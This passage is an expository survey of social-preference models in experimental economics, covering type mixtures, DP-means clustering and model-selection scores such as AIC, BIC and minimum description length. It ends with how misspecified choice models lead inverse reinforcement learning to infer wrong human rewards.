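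These weights predict what the same person will do in other games. In the public goods game, two players had £10 each, and every £1 contributed paid each of them 70p. Contributing £1 costs the contributor a net 30p and reduces their lead over the other player by £1, so nobody with β below 0.3 should contribute.

The fourth game was a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first. If the first player cooperated, the second could either cooperate too, so that each got £14, or defect, so that the second got £17 and the first got £7. Defecting earns the second player £3 more but puts them £10 ahead, so people with β below 0.3 should defect and everyone else should cooperate.

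| Decision | Who should do it | Number expected | Number who did | Among those who should | Among the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | β above 0.5 | 33 | 29 | 55% | 42% |
| Contribute nothing | β below 0.3 | 20 | 17 | 35% | 24% |
| Cooperate as first player | α below 0.52 | 30 | 21 | 33% | 35% |
| Defect after the other cooperates | β below 0.3 | 20 | 38 | 80% | 54% |

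In the first three rows, the number of people who made each choice did not differ significantly from the number the theory predicts. But the people predicted to make each choice were not significantly more likely to make it than the others. Of the 20 people predicted to contribute nothing, 13 contributed. In the last row, the predicted total is badly wrong. There, β does help to predict who defected, but the difference is only marginally significant.

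The last row is also the only one whose prediction doesn't depend on what players expect from each other. Someone with a high β should still contribute nothing if they think their partner won't contribute, so differences in expectations might explain some of the failed predictions. They are unlikely to explain all of them, because contributions should still have risen with β unless people with a high β were more pessimistic, and the correlation between the two was only 0.13.

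Measurement error could also weaken the correlations, because each person played each game only once. Still, people who returned a partner's cooperation also tended to contribute more (a correlation of 0.41) and to make higher ultimatum offers (0.49). Blanco and colleagues therefore think that different motives matter in different games, and that one formula can reproduce the average effect of each. The theory would seem to work very well if we looked only at averages. When they fitted a single α and β to everyone's choices, they got 0.91 and 0.38, close to the averages of 0.85 and 0.315 that Fehr and Schmidt had assumed.

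### Finding types without naming them first

An economist can assume that the population consists of a few types, instead of using one set of weights for everyone or a separate set for each person. In many studies, researchers define the types in advance, for example as selfish, altruistic and inequality averse, and then count how many people fit each one. They can't discover a type they hadn't thought of this way.

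A finite mixture model estimates the types from the data. The analyst chooses a utility formula, a rule for choice noise such as softmax, and the number of types, but not the weights that define each type. The program starts with a guess at the weights and at each type's share of the population. It then calculates how probable each person's choices would be if that person belonged to each type. If type *k* has share π*ₖ* and would make this person's choices with probability *fₖ*, the probability that the person belongs to type *k* is

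π*ₖfₖ* / Σ π*ⱼfⱼ*

where the sum runs over all the types. Next, the program re-estimates each type's weights, counting each person in proportion to these probabilities, and updates the shares. It repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, applied this method to 160 students in Zurich. Each student made 117 choices between two divisions of money, and faced the same choices again three months later. In some of the choices, the other player had first done something kind or unkind. The formula was Charness and Rabin's two-person version, with a weight on the other player's money of ρ when the student was ahead and σ when the student was behind, plus terms for reciprocity. Students could be assigned more clearly to three types than to two or four. The table shows the estimates from the first session.

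| Type | Share | ρ (ahead) | σ (behind) | Would pay when ahead | Would pay when behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | 40% | 0.46 | 0.16 | 86 cents to give $1 | 19 cents to give $1 |
| Moderately altruistic | 47% | 0.13 | 0.07 | 15 cents to give $1 | 7 cents to give $1 |
| Behindness averse | 12% | −0.15 (not significant) | −0.44 | nothing reliable | 30 cents to take away $1 |

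The amounts in the last two columns follow from the weights. When a strong altruist is ahead, giving up a dollar lowers their utility by 1 − 0.46 = 0.54, and a dollar for the other person raises it by 0.46, so they would pay at most 0.46/0.54 of a dollar. For the behindness-averse type, giving up a dollar lowers utility by 1.44, and taking a dollar from the other person raises it by only 0.44, so they would pay at most 0.44/1.44 of a dollar, or about 30 cents, rather than the 78 cents the paper gives.

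A single model fitted to all the students describes someone who would pay about 33 cents to give another person $1 when ahead and 10 cents when behind. No type resembles this person. The single model also implies that people reduce someone else's payoff only by mistake, although up to 20 percent of students reduced it in some choices.

Reciprocity was weaker than these concerns about payoffs. A kind act raised the weight strong altruists put on the other person's money by 0.15 in the first session and 0.10 in the second, but had no effect on moderate altruists. Unkind acts lowered the weight by less than 0.1 in both groups.

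The types changed little in three months, and 76 percent of students stayed in the same one. But only 9 of the 19 behindness-averse students did, so someone classified this way has about an even chance of being classified differently the next time.

### Predicting behaviour in new games

Bruhin and colleagues also used the types to predict what the students would do in ten trust games. Personality, cognitive ability and demographics explained 6 percent of the variation in whether students repaid trust. Adding predictions based on the three types raised this to 35 percent, compared with 34 percent for predictions based on weights estimated separately for each student.

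Some of this improvement probably has little to do with types. The cost of repaying trust varied from nothing to 900 points, and the comparison model used only personal details, so it could not account for that cost. Even a model with one type would have predicted that people repay less often when it costs more. The other two figures are close, which is better evidence that three types capture most of what the individual estimates can predict.

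Some predictions based on the types were clearly wrong. Behindness-averse students were predicted never to repay trust, but when it was cheap they did so about as often as the moderate altruists. In two further games, both groups of altruists punished unkind choices although their weights implied that they never would. Bruhin and colleagues suspect that people react more strongly when another player's intentions are obvious.

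### Three different types among Swiss adults

In *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023) looked for types of people without assuming a utility formula. Their participants were 1,731 Swiss adults, 467 of whom took part in both 2017 and 2020. Each participant made twelve decisions, with seven options each, about raising or lowering another person's payoff. Epper and colleagues used the same decisions to compare Swiss adults with students.

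The method, called DP-means, comes from Bayesian statistics. It scores each decision from 0 to 1, usually with 1 for the option that pays the chooser most, so each person becomes a point in twelve-dimensional space. At first everyone belongs to one cluster, centred on the average. If a person's squared distance from every centre is more than a limit λ, that person starts a new cluster. Everyone else joins the nearest cluster. The program then moves each centre to the average of its cluster's members and repeats these steps until nobody changes cluster.

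The researcher doesn't say what the clusters should look like, but the choice of λ determines how many there are. Fehr and colleagues chose three because going from one cluster to three made the description much more accurate, while adding a fourth helped very little. Using two clusters grouped together people with very different preferences.

They applied the method separately to four data sets: the people who took part only in 2017, those who took part only in 2020, and the repeat participants in each year. The same three types appeared every time. Inequality-averse people made up 45 to 54 percent, altruistic people 30 to 42 percent, and mostly selfish people 10 to 24 percent. Epper and colleagues' 815 adults appear to be the 2017 participants, so this evidence overlaps with their results.

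To test the types, Fehr and colleagues fitted Fehr and Schmidt's formula to the twelve decisions, allowing α and β to be positive or negative. They then predicted the same people's choices in new decisions. The table shows how often each model predicted the exact option. Guessing would be right about 14 percent of the time.

| Data set | One model for everyone | Three types | Separate weights for each person | Machine learning |
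|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat participants, 2017 | 65% | 73% | 70% | 33% |
| Repeat participants, 2020 | 49% | 67% | 68% | 29% |
| 2017 only | 64% | 72% | 70% | 29% |
| 2020 only | 51% | 67% | 68% | 28% |

Three types predicted about as well as separate weights for each person. This could happen even if people within a type differ, because twelve decisions give a noisy estimate of one person's weights, and averaging over a type removes some of the noise. The individual model also used information from the whole group, by pulling unusual estimates towards the average.

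The machine learning method was gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. It reproduced at least 97 percent of the choices it was trained on but predicted the new ones poorly. In the original decisions, the equal split was always the middle option. In the new ones, one person got more than the other whichever option the participant chose, so an inequality-averse person would often switch from the middle to one end. The formula can predict this switch because it includes the gap between the payoffs. The machine learning program's only inputs were the endpoints of each set of options and the identity of the person choosing.

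Fehr and colleagues conclude that economic theory is more useful than machine learning for predicting choices in unfamiliar situations. Their test supports this only for the one program they used, with one set of inputs. A program that was also given the payoff gaps, or that fitted the original choices less closely, might have done better.

### Why the two studies found different types

The largest group differs between the two studies. Inequality-averse people, who dislike both being ahead of others and being behind them, make up about half of the Swiss adults, but no type among the Zurich students clearly dislikes both.

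Part of the reason is that students differ from the general population, since Epper and colleagues found no inequality-averse group among students either. The options may matter too, because the Zurich students could never choose an equal split. Güth, Huck and Müller found in 2001 that 71 percent of proposers in a small ultimatum game chose an equal split of 10 each over keeping 17 and offering 3. When the equal split was replaced with 9 for the proposer and 11 for the responder, only 33 percent chose the fairer option. Some people may want exact equality but care little about near equality.

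The studies may disagree about selfishness partly because the cost of helping differed. Bruhin and colleagues included many choices in which helping cost very little, and found no purely selfish type. A moderate altruist who would pay 15 cents to give someone a dollar looks selfish if helping costs 50 cents, as in one decision that Fehr and colleagues describe. Epper's student results fit this explanation, since the selfish share (55 percent) is not far from Bruhin's share of moderate altruists (47 percent), and the altruistic share (41 percent) is close to Bruhin's share of strong altruists (40 percent). Fehr and Charness's review *Social Preferences* (2025) concludes that most people have some kind of social preference and that purely self-interested people are a minority. The size of that minority will depend on how much helping costs in the experiment.

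A method can also find only the motives that its formula and games allow. Van Leeuwen and Alger (2024), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, added a motive that neither study included. Someone with Kantian morality, in their sense, gives some weight to what would happen if everyone acted as they do. In Blanco's public goods game, contributing £1 costs a player 30p, but the player would gain 40p if the partner did the same. A player who gives weight κ to that gain and 1 − κ to the loss, even one who cares nothing about the partner's payoff, contributes if 0.4κ is greater than 0.3(1 − κ), or κ is above about 0.43. Van Leeuwen and Alger found that two types described their participants well, one combining Kantian morality with inequality aversion and the other with spite.

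### What carries over to a new person

Every prediction in the two studies that sorted people into types used the same person's earlier choices, at least to decide which type the person belonged to. An AI learning a stranger's values has only each type's share of the population to start with, but it can update those probabilities quickly.

Suppose the learner meets another Zurich student, who is well ahead of someone else and gives up 1.50 francs to give that person 3 francs more. Bruhin's estimates, including those of choice noise, imply that a strong altruist would do this 74 percent of the time, a moderate altruist 5 percent and a behindness-averse person 15 percent. The probability that the student is a strong altruist then rises from 40 to 88 percent under the formula for type membership.

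A refusal would be less informative, leaving a 68 percent chance that the student is a moderate altruist and a 16 percent chance for each of the other types. The learner still couldn't reliably predict whether this student would pay to help or to hurt someone who was ahead. That would require data on a choice the student made while behind.

If the new person is not a student, the shares could mislead the learner. The Zurich estimates contain no inequality-averse type, so the formula would give that type zero probability whatever the person did. The learner should therefore include types found in other populations, even if it assigns them a low probability.

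A learner should also allow for differences within each type. Bruhin and colleagues found considerable variation within the types they identified, and Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) found in *Inferring Hidden Motives* that people seem to allow for such variation when they learn about one another. Participants watched others divide money and predicted what those people would do next. A model in which people gradually adjust their estimates of another person's weights fitted these predictions better than models in which they sort others into types. The participants were unpaid undergraduates, and the result concerns how people judge others rather than what others want. A learner could similarly start from the average weights of the most likely type and move towards the person's own as it sees more of their choices.

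Those choices need to come from more than one kind of situation. Blanco and colleagues measured people's weights directly and still could not predict who would contribute to a public good. If a learner identifies someone's type from how they divide money, its predictions of what that person would want should be much less certain when the outcome also depends on someone else's decision.

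## Scoring rival models that fit almost equally well

Economists have to choose a utility function before they can sort people into types, and several functions often fit the same choices about equally well. Choosing whichever fits best favours flexible functions, whether or not they are true. For example, a theory that people are indifferent between all outcomes fits any choices perfectly, so it can't predict which ones they will make. A model of altruism includes selfishness as the case where the weight on other people is zero, so it always fits at least as well as a model of selfishness, even if nobody is altruistic. When people choose partly at random, a flexible model can also fit some of the randomness, which makes its predictions of new choices worse.

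Economists use several scores that weigh a model's fit against its flexibility. One small data set is enough to show how the scores work and how often they rank models differently.

### Eight strategies and five theories

The data come from *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma* (Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues, 2020), in which 96 students in Zurich played a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first. If both cooperate, each gets 30 points, and if both defect, each gets 10. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 5 and the defector gets 50. Before learning which role they would play, students chose a first move, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection. Three letters record these choices in order, so CCD means cooperating as first mover, cooperating in reply to cooperation and defecting in reply to defection.

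| Strategy | CCD | DDD | CDD | CCC | DDC | DCD | DCC | CDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 33 | 32 | 13 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, worked out which of these strategies each of five theories allows. For simplicity, Cueva assumed that all first movers knew how second movers actually behaved, with 47 percent returning cooperation and 16 percent cooperating after a defection.

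- Selfish second movers always defect. As first movers they expect 0.47 × 30 + 0.53 × 5 = 16.75 points from cooperating and 0.16 × 50 + 0.84 × 10 = 16.40 from defecting, so they cooperate. The only strategy allowed is CDD.
- Altruists add θ times the other player's payoff to their own, with θ between 0 and 1. Returning cooperation costs them 20 points and gives the other player 25, so it requires a θ of at least 0.8. Cooperating with a defector costs 5 and gives 40, which requires only 0.125. An altruist who returns cooperation therefore also cooperates with defectors, so CCD is impossible.
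- Inequality-averse people follow Fehr and Schmidt's formula, with α at least as large as β. They never cooperate with a defector, because it costs them money and leaves them behind. They return cooperation if β is at least 4/9, but α is then at least 4/9 too, which makes cooperating first too risky.
- Conditional welfare is Charness and Rabin's two-person formula, with a weight of ρ on the other player when ahead and σ when behind. Neither weight can be negative, and σ cannot exceed ρ. These people always cooperate as first movers, and any combination of replies is possible.
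- Homo Moralis is a person with the Kantian morality described in the previous section, who puts a weight of κ on what they would earn if both players used their strategy. Two CCD players earn 30 each, while two CDD players average 27.5. Switching from CDD to CCD therefore gains 2.5 points on the Kantian calculation. Against someone who cooperates first, it costs 20 points as second mover, or 10 averaged over both roles. Homo Moralis switches if 2.5κ is at least 10(1 − κ), which requires a κ of at least 0.8.

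### Hit rate minus area

In 1983, Selten and Krischker proposed scoring a theory by its hit rate minus its area. The hit rate is the share of people whose behaviour the theory allows, and the area is the share of all possible behaviour that it allows. A theory that allows everything or nothing scores zero, and a theory that allows a random set of behaviours scores zero on average.

| Theory | Strategies allowed | Hit rate | Area | Score |
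|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfishness | CDD | 13.5% | 12.5% | 0.01 |
| Altruism | CCC, CDC, CDD | 21.9% | 37.5% | −0.16 |
| Inequality aversion | CDD, DCD, DDD | 50.0% | 37.5% | 0.13 |
| Conditional welfare | CCC, CCD, CDC, CDD | 56.3% | 50.0% | 0.06 |
| Homo Moralis | CCC, CCD, CDD | 55.2% | 37.5% | 0.18 |

Conditional welfare has the highest hit rate, but it fits only one more student than Homo Moralis, the one who played CDC. Allowing CDC adds an eighth to its area, so Homo Moralis gets the higher score.

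Even the highest-scoring theory falls far short of the best possible score. A theory that allowed only CCD, DDD and CDD would score 0.44. None of the five theories allows both CCD and DDD, although two thirds of the students played one or the other.

The scores also depend on what first movers expect. If they expected 45 percent of second movers to return cooperation, rather than 47 percent, selfish first movers would defect. Selfishness would then predict DDD instead of CDD, and its score would rise to 0.21. Homo Moralis would still come first, with 0.39, but inequality aversion would drop from second place to fourth.

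The expectations that students reported to Miettinen and colleagues varied much more than that. Students who always defected as second movers thought on average that 35 percent of others would return cooperation, while conditional cooperators thought 67 percent would. Conditional welfare and Homo Moralis could each explain the choices of more than 80 percent of the students when the models used each student's own expectations and separate weights for students who played different strategies.

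### Penalties for extra parameters

Selten's score treats all misses alike, even if one choice was nearly optimal under the theory and another was a serious mistake. Models with choice noise avoid this because they give every choice a probability. The likelihood *L* is the probability that the model gives to all the observed choices together. The two most common scores add a penalty for each of the model's *k* parameters:

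AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

Here *n* is the number of observations, and lower scores are better. AIC estimates how well a model would predict new data. BIC approximates a Bayesian comparison of how probable the models are, and its penalty is larger than AIC's except in very small samples.

Miettinen and colleagues calculated both scores using the students' own expectations. They first fitted one set of weights to everyone, then separate weights to four groups of students, grouped by their replies as second movers. They also included a reciprocity model, which adds a third parameter to conditional welfare to reduce concern for someone who has defected.

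| Model | Parameters | Hit rate minus area, four groups | AIC, one group | AIC, four groups | BIC, four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfishness | 0 | 0.16 | 389 | 316 | 316 |
| Altruism | 1 | 0.02 | 391 | 309 | 323 |
| Homo Moralis | 1 | **0.33** | 391 | 274 | 289 |
| Inequality aversion | 2 | 0.28 | **350** | 234 | 263 |
| Conditional welfare | 2 | 0.26 | 360 | 179 | **208** |
| Reciprocity | 3 | 0.26 | 362 | **174** | 218 |

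A different model scores best in each column. With one set of weights, the best estimates of θ and κ are both zero, so altruism and Homo Moralis make the same predictions as selfishness but score 2 points worse because each has an extra parameter. With four groups, reciprocity has four more parameters than conditional welfare and lowers −2 ln *L* by about 13. AIC adds 8 points for these parameters, so reciprocity scores better. BIC adds about 23, because the students made 288 decisions and ln 288 is about 5.7, so conditional welfare scores better. The four-group scores make all the models look better than they should, since the groups are based on replies that the models are supposed to explain.

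Cueva left reciprocity out of the reanalysis because these data could not distinguish it from conditional welfare. A second mover in this game risks falling behind only after the first mover has defected, so we cannot separate concern for someone who is ahead from concern for someone who has been unkind. Even with the students' own expectations, reciprocity could explain only one more student's choices.

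The number of parameters is also a poor measure of a model's flexibility. In Cueva's analysis, altruism and Homo Moralis have one parameter and inequality aversion has two, but each model allows three strategies. Conditional welfare also has two parameters but allows four. The limits on the parameters matter as much as their number. Inequality aversion and conditional welfare differ only in these limits, and without the limits Miettinen and colleagues could explain the choices of 95 percent of the students.

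### Testing on hidden data

Breitmoser compared models of choice noise using cross-validation, which avoids counting parameters by repeatedly hiding part of the data and predicting it from the rest. Each student in Zurich made only three decisions, so hiding one would leave two to estimate that student's weights from.

Cross-validation can also pick the wrong model even when one of the candidates is true. Cueva simulated people valuing lotteries according to one of two theories, each with two parameters. In the first, people care less about each extra dollar as they get richer, and in the second, they misjudge probabilities. The second theory can produce a much wider range of choices. When the first theory was true, AIC and BIC identified it in 48 percent of simulations and cross-validation in 68 percent. The first theory's parameters had similar effects on choices, so their estimates varied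 widely between samples, which made the theory's predictions unreliable even when it was true.

Fudenberg and his co-authors measure fit and flexibility separately. A model's completeness is how much it reduces a simple baseline's prediction error, as a share of the largest possible reduction. If the baseline's error is 10, the lowest possible error is 4 and the model's error is 7, the model's completeness is 50 percent. To measure restrictiveness, the opposite of flexibility, they generate artificial data sets, fit the model to each and compare its average error with the baseline's. A model that fits almost any artificial data has a restrictiveness near zero.

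These measures rule out a model that is both less complete and less restrictive than another. They don't settle choices like the one between conditional welfare and Homo Moralis, where one theory explains slightly more of the behavior and the other is compatible with fewer patterns of behavior.

### Models as codes

Minimum description length combines fit and flexibility in one number. Suppose we record each student's strategy in zeros and ones. With eight possible strategies, a code that treats them all alike needs 3 bits per student, or 288 bits in total. A better code uses shorter sequences for common strategies than for rare ones. The ideal length for a strategy with probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits, so a theory that gives high probabilities to what people did shortens the record.

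To account for flexibility, Cueva finds the highest probability that a theory can give each strategy under any permitted weights. These probabilities usually add up to more than one, so Cueva divides each by their sum. The logarithm of the sum is the theory's complexity. It depends on the theory and the available choices but not on what people chose, so an experimenter can calculate it before collecting data.

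Homo Moralis without noise can give each of its three strategies a probability of 1. Cueva gives each of the other five a probability of 1/8, to allow for misses. These values sum to 3.625, so an allowed strategy takes log₂ 3.625 = 1.86 bits and any other takes 4.86. With 53 hits and 43 misses, the average is 3.20 bits, more than with the code that uses no theory.

Cueva then added choice noise with the softmax rule. The table shows how much each theory shortens the record. A negative number means the theory makes the record longer.

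| Theory | Parameters, excluding noise | Complexity with noise | Saving without noise | Saving with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfishness | 0 | 1.17 bits | −16.7% | −5.5% |
| Altruism | 1 | 1.98 bits | −40.1% | −24.4% |
| Homo Moralis | 1 | 1.95 bits | −6.7% | 10.7% |
| Inequality aversion | 2 | 1.93 bits | −11.9% | −4.0% |
| Conditional welfare | 2 | 2.30 bits | −16.1% | 0.2% |

Homo Moralis scores best on this measure as well as on Selten's, but it shortens the record by only about a tenth. A code based on the students' actual frequencies would need 2.29 bits per student, a saving of 24 percent. Homo Moralis therefore achieves about 45 percent of the possible saving, a figure equivalent to completeness for codes.

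Noise helps Homo Moralis mainly because of the 32 students who played DDD. A selfish first mover gains only 0.35 points by cooperating, so defecting is a small mistake, and the noisy model can give DDD a probability of 0.41 instead of 1/8. Without this change, Homo Moralis would not shorten the record. The result therefore depends on the assumption that all students had the same expectations, because those expectations give the two first moves almost the same expected payoff.

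In the lottery simulations, minimum description length identified the true theory 99 percent of the time, whichever of the two it was, which is a good reason to prefer it to counting parameters. But the true theory was always among the candidates in these simulations, and an experimenter studying generosity can't be sure that any of the candidates is true.

### Searching 526 utility functions

Stanley and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by testing many more candidates on a wider range of choices. They had 73 undergraduates choose between two divisions of points and predict one another's choices, with about 120 responses each. The four payoffs in each choice, one per person in each division, were drawn at random from 1 to 5 points, which makes 5⁴ = 625 possible payoff structures. The 526 candidate functions combined 17 features, such as concern for the other person, separate weights for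 being ahead and behind, and exponents that make large amounts count more or less than proportionally.

The function with the best BIC score has seven parameters. Four are weights on the chooser's own gain compared with the other option, the other person's gain, being behind and being ahead. The other three are exponents, one for the chooser's gain, one for the other person's gain and one for both kinds of inequality. The next-best function scored 17 points worse.

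To check the procedure, Stanley and colleagues simulated 73 people who followed the winning function, then fitted all 526 functions to the simulated choices. The true function ranked first whenever each simulated person played more than 76 games, so the procedure can find the seven-parameter function when it is true. But most of the simulations used that function, so they don't show how often it would rank first when a simpler one is true, which is the more worrying mistake.

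Stanley and colleagues fitted seven parameters to each of 73 students, or 511 in all, but their BIC penalised the winning function for only seven. If the penalty covered every fitted parameter, a function with four parameters per person would have the best AIC score, and one with two or three would have the best BIC score. The four-parameter function has a single weight for inequality in either direction. The study found that people mind being ahead more than being behind, the reverse of what Fehr and Schmidt assumed, but that finding depends on separate weights that a stricter penalty would remove.

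### The ranks of the older theories

None of the well-known theories came close to winning.

| Theory | Rank out of 526 | BIC points behind the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Constant elasticity (Andreoni and Miller) | 255 | 1,847 |
| Conditional welfare (Charness and Rabin) | 268 | 1,934 |
| Weighted sum of the two payoffs | 273 | 1,951 |
| Inequality aversion (Fehr and Schmidt) | 292 | 2,118 |
| Maximin and efficiency (Engelmann and Strobel) | 338 | 2,441 |
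| ERC (Bolton and Ockenfels) | 454 | 3,136 |

These ranks may be too harsh on some of the older theories, because the program may not have found their best weights. A function containing only the chooser's own payoff, raised to a power, was 1,444 points behind the winner and beat every theory in the table. The constant-elasticity form becomes that function when the weight on the other person is zero, apart from a difference in scale that the noise parameter can absorb. It should therefore fit at least as well, but its BIC is about 400 points worse, and the penalty for its extra parameter accounts for only 9 of those points. Stanley and colleagues checked for this kind of failure, but only between functions that differ in a single feature.

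### Two functions for one group of students

The winning function was the best single choice for the group, but it wasn't the best for most of the students. When Stanley and colleagues picked the best pair of functions, the winner fitted 36 students better and the second function fitted the other 37 better. The second function measures payoffs as gains or losses from the midpoint of 3 points, and weights losses separately from gains.

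Adding the second function improved the overall fit only slightly. Fitting each student with their own best function would give the largest possible improvement over guessing. The winning function alone achieved 95.4 percent of that improvement, and the pair achieved 98.1 percent. The number of functions to use came out as three, four, five or eight, depending on the rule for choosing it. An AI could therefore predict these students' choices well without knowing which function describes a particular student.

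Finding the right function would not guarantee accurate weights either. Stanley and colleagues simulated people with known parameters, then estimated those parameters from 60 choices per person. The average correlation between true and estimated values was 0.97 for the best one-parameter function, 0.63 for the best with seven parameters and 0.44 for the best with nine. In the seven-parameter function, the correlation was 0.86 for the weight on the other person's gain and 0.60 for the weight on being ahead, but below 0.4 for two of the exponents. Group averages were more reliable than individual estimates.

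The participants were students who had only eight seconds for each response. They received course credit rather than money, so giving up points cost them no money. The results are therefore better evidence about how to compare utility functions than about how generous people are.

All 526 candidate functions include only payoffs and leave out what happened in earlier rounds. But the students met the same people repeatedly and switched roles, so they could repay a generous choice or retaliate for a selfish one. A student who was getting even would therefore seem to dislike other people's gains. A third of the students had a negative weight on the other person's payoff, and we can't tell from the study how many of them would have treated a complete stranger the same way.

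## What a value learner gets wrong when it assumes the wrong motive

If none of the theories being compared includes the true motive, one of them will still score best, and a value learner will act on that wrong theory.

### How a system infers rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning is the main technique for working out what people want by looking at what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The inverse method infers the reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell introduced it in 2000. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists had been solving nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice.

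Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three usual models of how rewards lead to choices: people choose perfectly, they follow the softmax rule, or they maximise reward plus a bonus for varying their actions. Write π(*a* | *s*; θ) for the probability, under the assumed model, that someone whose rewards have parameters θ takes action *a* in situation *s*. The system then picks the θ that maximises

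Σ log π(*a* | *s*; θ)

where the sum runs over all the recorded choices. The record supplies the actions and situations, but the designers supply π. If π is wrong, the system still finds a best θ.

Even a π that fits perfectly can be explained in two ways. Economists usually attribute softmax noise to passing tastes that the observer can't see, while machine learning researchers attribute it to a preference for varied behaviour. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two explanations produce identical choices. So we can't tell from the record whether an unusually large gift was exactly what the person wanted that day or whether they were just varying their behaviour.

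### A warm-glow giver mistaken for an altruist

Suppose a person repeatedly gets $10 and always gives $5 away. The motive is warm glow, so the person maximises ln(*x*) + ln(*g*), where *x* is the money kept and *g* is the gift. The learner considers only pure altruism, so it assumes the person maximises ln(*x*) + *k* ln(*y*), where *y* is what the recipient ends up with, and tries to estimate *k*.

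If the recipient starts with *R* dollars, then *x* = 10 − *g* and *y* = *R* + *g*. An altruist who gives anything gives until another dollar is worth the same kept or given:

1/(10 − *g*) = *k*/(*R* + *g*)

When the recipient starts with nothing, a gift of $5 implies 1/5 = *k*/5, so *k* = 1. When the recipient starts with $5, the same gift implies 1/5 = *k*/10, so *k* = 2. When the recipient starts with $20, an altruist values the first dollar at 1/10 if kept and *k*/20 if given, and so gives only if *k* is above 2. Every *k* from 1 to 2 therefore predicts no gift, but the person gives $5, which would require a *k* of 5.

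The table shows what the learner would give on the person's behalf after seeing different records. The last column uses a *k* of about 3.45, which minimises the squared errors over equal numbers of all three cases.

| Recipient starts with | Person gives | Learner with *k* = 1 | Learner with *k* = 2 | Learner with *k* = 3.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $5 | $5.00 | $6.67 | $7.76 |
| $5 | $5 | $2.50 | $5.00 | $6.63 |
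| $20 | $5 | $0 | $0 | $3.27 |

A learner that has only seen recipients with nothing settles on *k* = 1 and correctly predicts every choice it has seen. It then gives $2.50 to someone who already has $5. By the person's own formula, that is as bad as losing $1.34 of the $10 before choosing.

More varied data does not correct this learner's errors. After training on all three cases, it gives too much to poor recipients and too little to rich ones, and more data of the same kind would only reduce the uncertainty in its estimate of *k*. It might also attribute its errors to choice noise. With only the first two cases, for example, a *k* of 1.5 predicts gifts of $6 and $4, which are right on average.

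A more flexible model can do worse. If *k* can depend on the recipient's wealth, *R*, then *k* = 1 + *R*/5 fits every gift exactly, and the learner infers that the person cares five times as much about someone with $20 as about someone with nothing. If asked to divide a separate $10 between two such people, the learner would give them $5 each, whereas an altruist who cared equally about both would give all of it to the poorer one.

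### What behaviour leaves open

Some ambiguity remains even when the model of choice is correct. Skalse and Abate proved that, in a given environment, two reward functions rank all possible ways of behaving alike exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other:

- Scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- Potential shaping attaches a number Φ to each situation and adds γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation) to each reward. Here γ is the discount factor, the value today of a reward of 1 that comes one step later.
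- Redistribution changes the rewards for an action's different results but keeps their average the same. It also allows any change to the reward for a result that never happens.

Together, these changes can turn pure altruism into warm glow. Suppose a donation takes a day to arrive and γ is 0.9 per day. An altruist gets a reward of 1 when the charity receives the money. A warm-glow giver gets 0.9 on sending it and nothing later. Sending is worth 0.9 to both, so they donate in the same circumstances as long as every payment arrives. Setting Φ to 1 while the money is on its way moves the altruist's reward to the moment of sending. If half of all payments then fail, sending is worth only 0.45 to the altruist but still 0.9 to the warm-glow giver. If the effort of sending reduces the reward by 0.6, the altruist stops donating and the warm-glow giver continues.

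Watching how someone acts when their choices have new consequences can therefore help identify their reward function. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that seeing someone act in two sufficiently different environments identifies this function up to a constant.

That proof assumes a model of how the person chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens when the system must learn this too. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns rewards into actions and contains all the person's biases. With a suitable planner, any reward function can explain any behaviour. Someone who always gives $5 might want to give it, might have no preference and give out of habit, or might hate giving and always do the opposite of what they want.

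Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The habit explanation is among the simplest, because it needs little more than a list of what the person does. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length, so a sensible explanation and its opposite are about equally simple. The argument isn't fully formal, since program length depends on the programming language and nobody has precisely defined a reasonable language.

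Some assumptions therefore have to come from outside the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and point out that people must share some of them, because they often agree about who is being irrational. Economists make a normative assumption when they treat refusing a free dollar as a mistake rather than as a sign of disliking money.

### When small errors matter

The practical worry is that a value learner's model of human choice will be slightly wrong, not that it will assume people do the opposite of what they want. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports one result that supports this worry and one that eases it.

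When actions are continuous, such as amounts of money, a learner can infer a badly wrong reward function even if its model of human choice is almost right. However small the permitted error, some pattern of choices stays within it in every situation but leads the learner to a reward function whose squared distance from the true one is more than half the maximum possible. Hong and colleagues constructed such a pattern by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions in the learner's data and leaving neighbouring actions alone. They think it is unlikely in practice.

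The encouraging result depends on a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward for something makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make that action more likely again. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most a constant times the average gap between the true and assumed choice probabilities. A better model of people therefore lowers the upper limit on that error. The condition can fail even in simple navigation problems, but in small grid worlds and a Moon-landing game, with both simulated biases and real players, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward.

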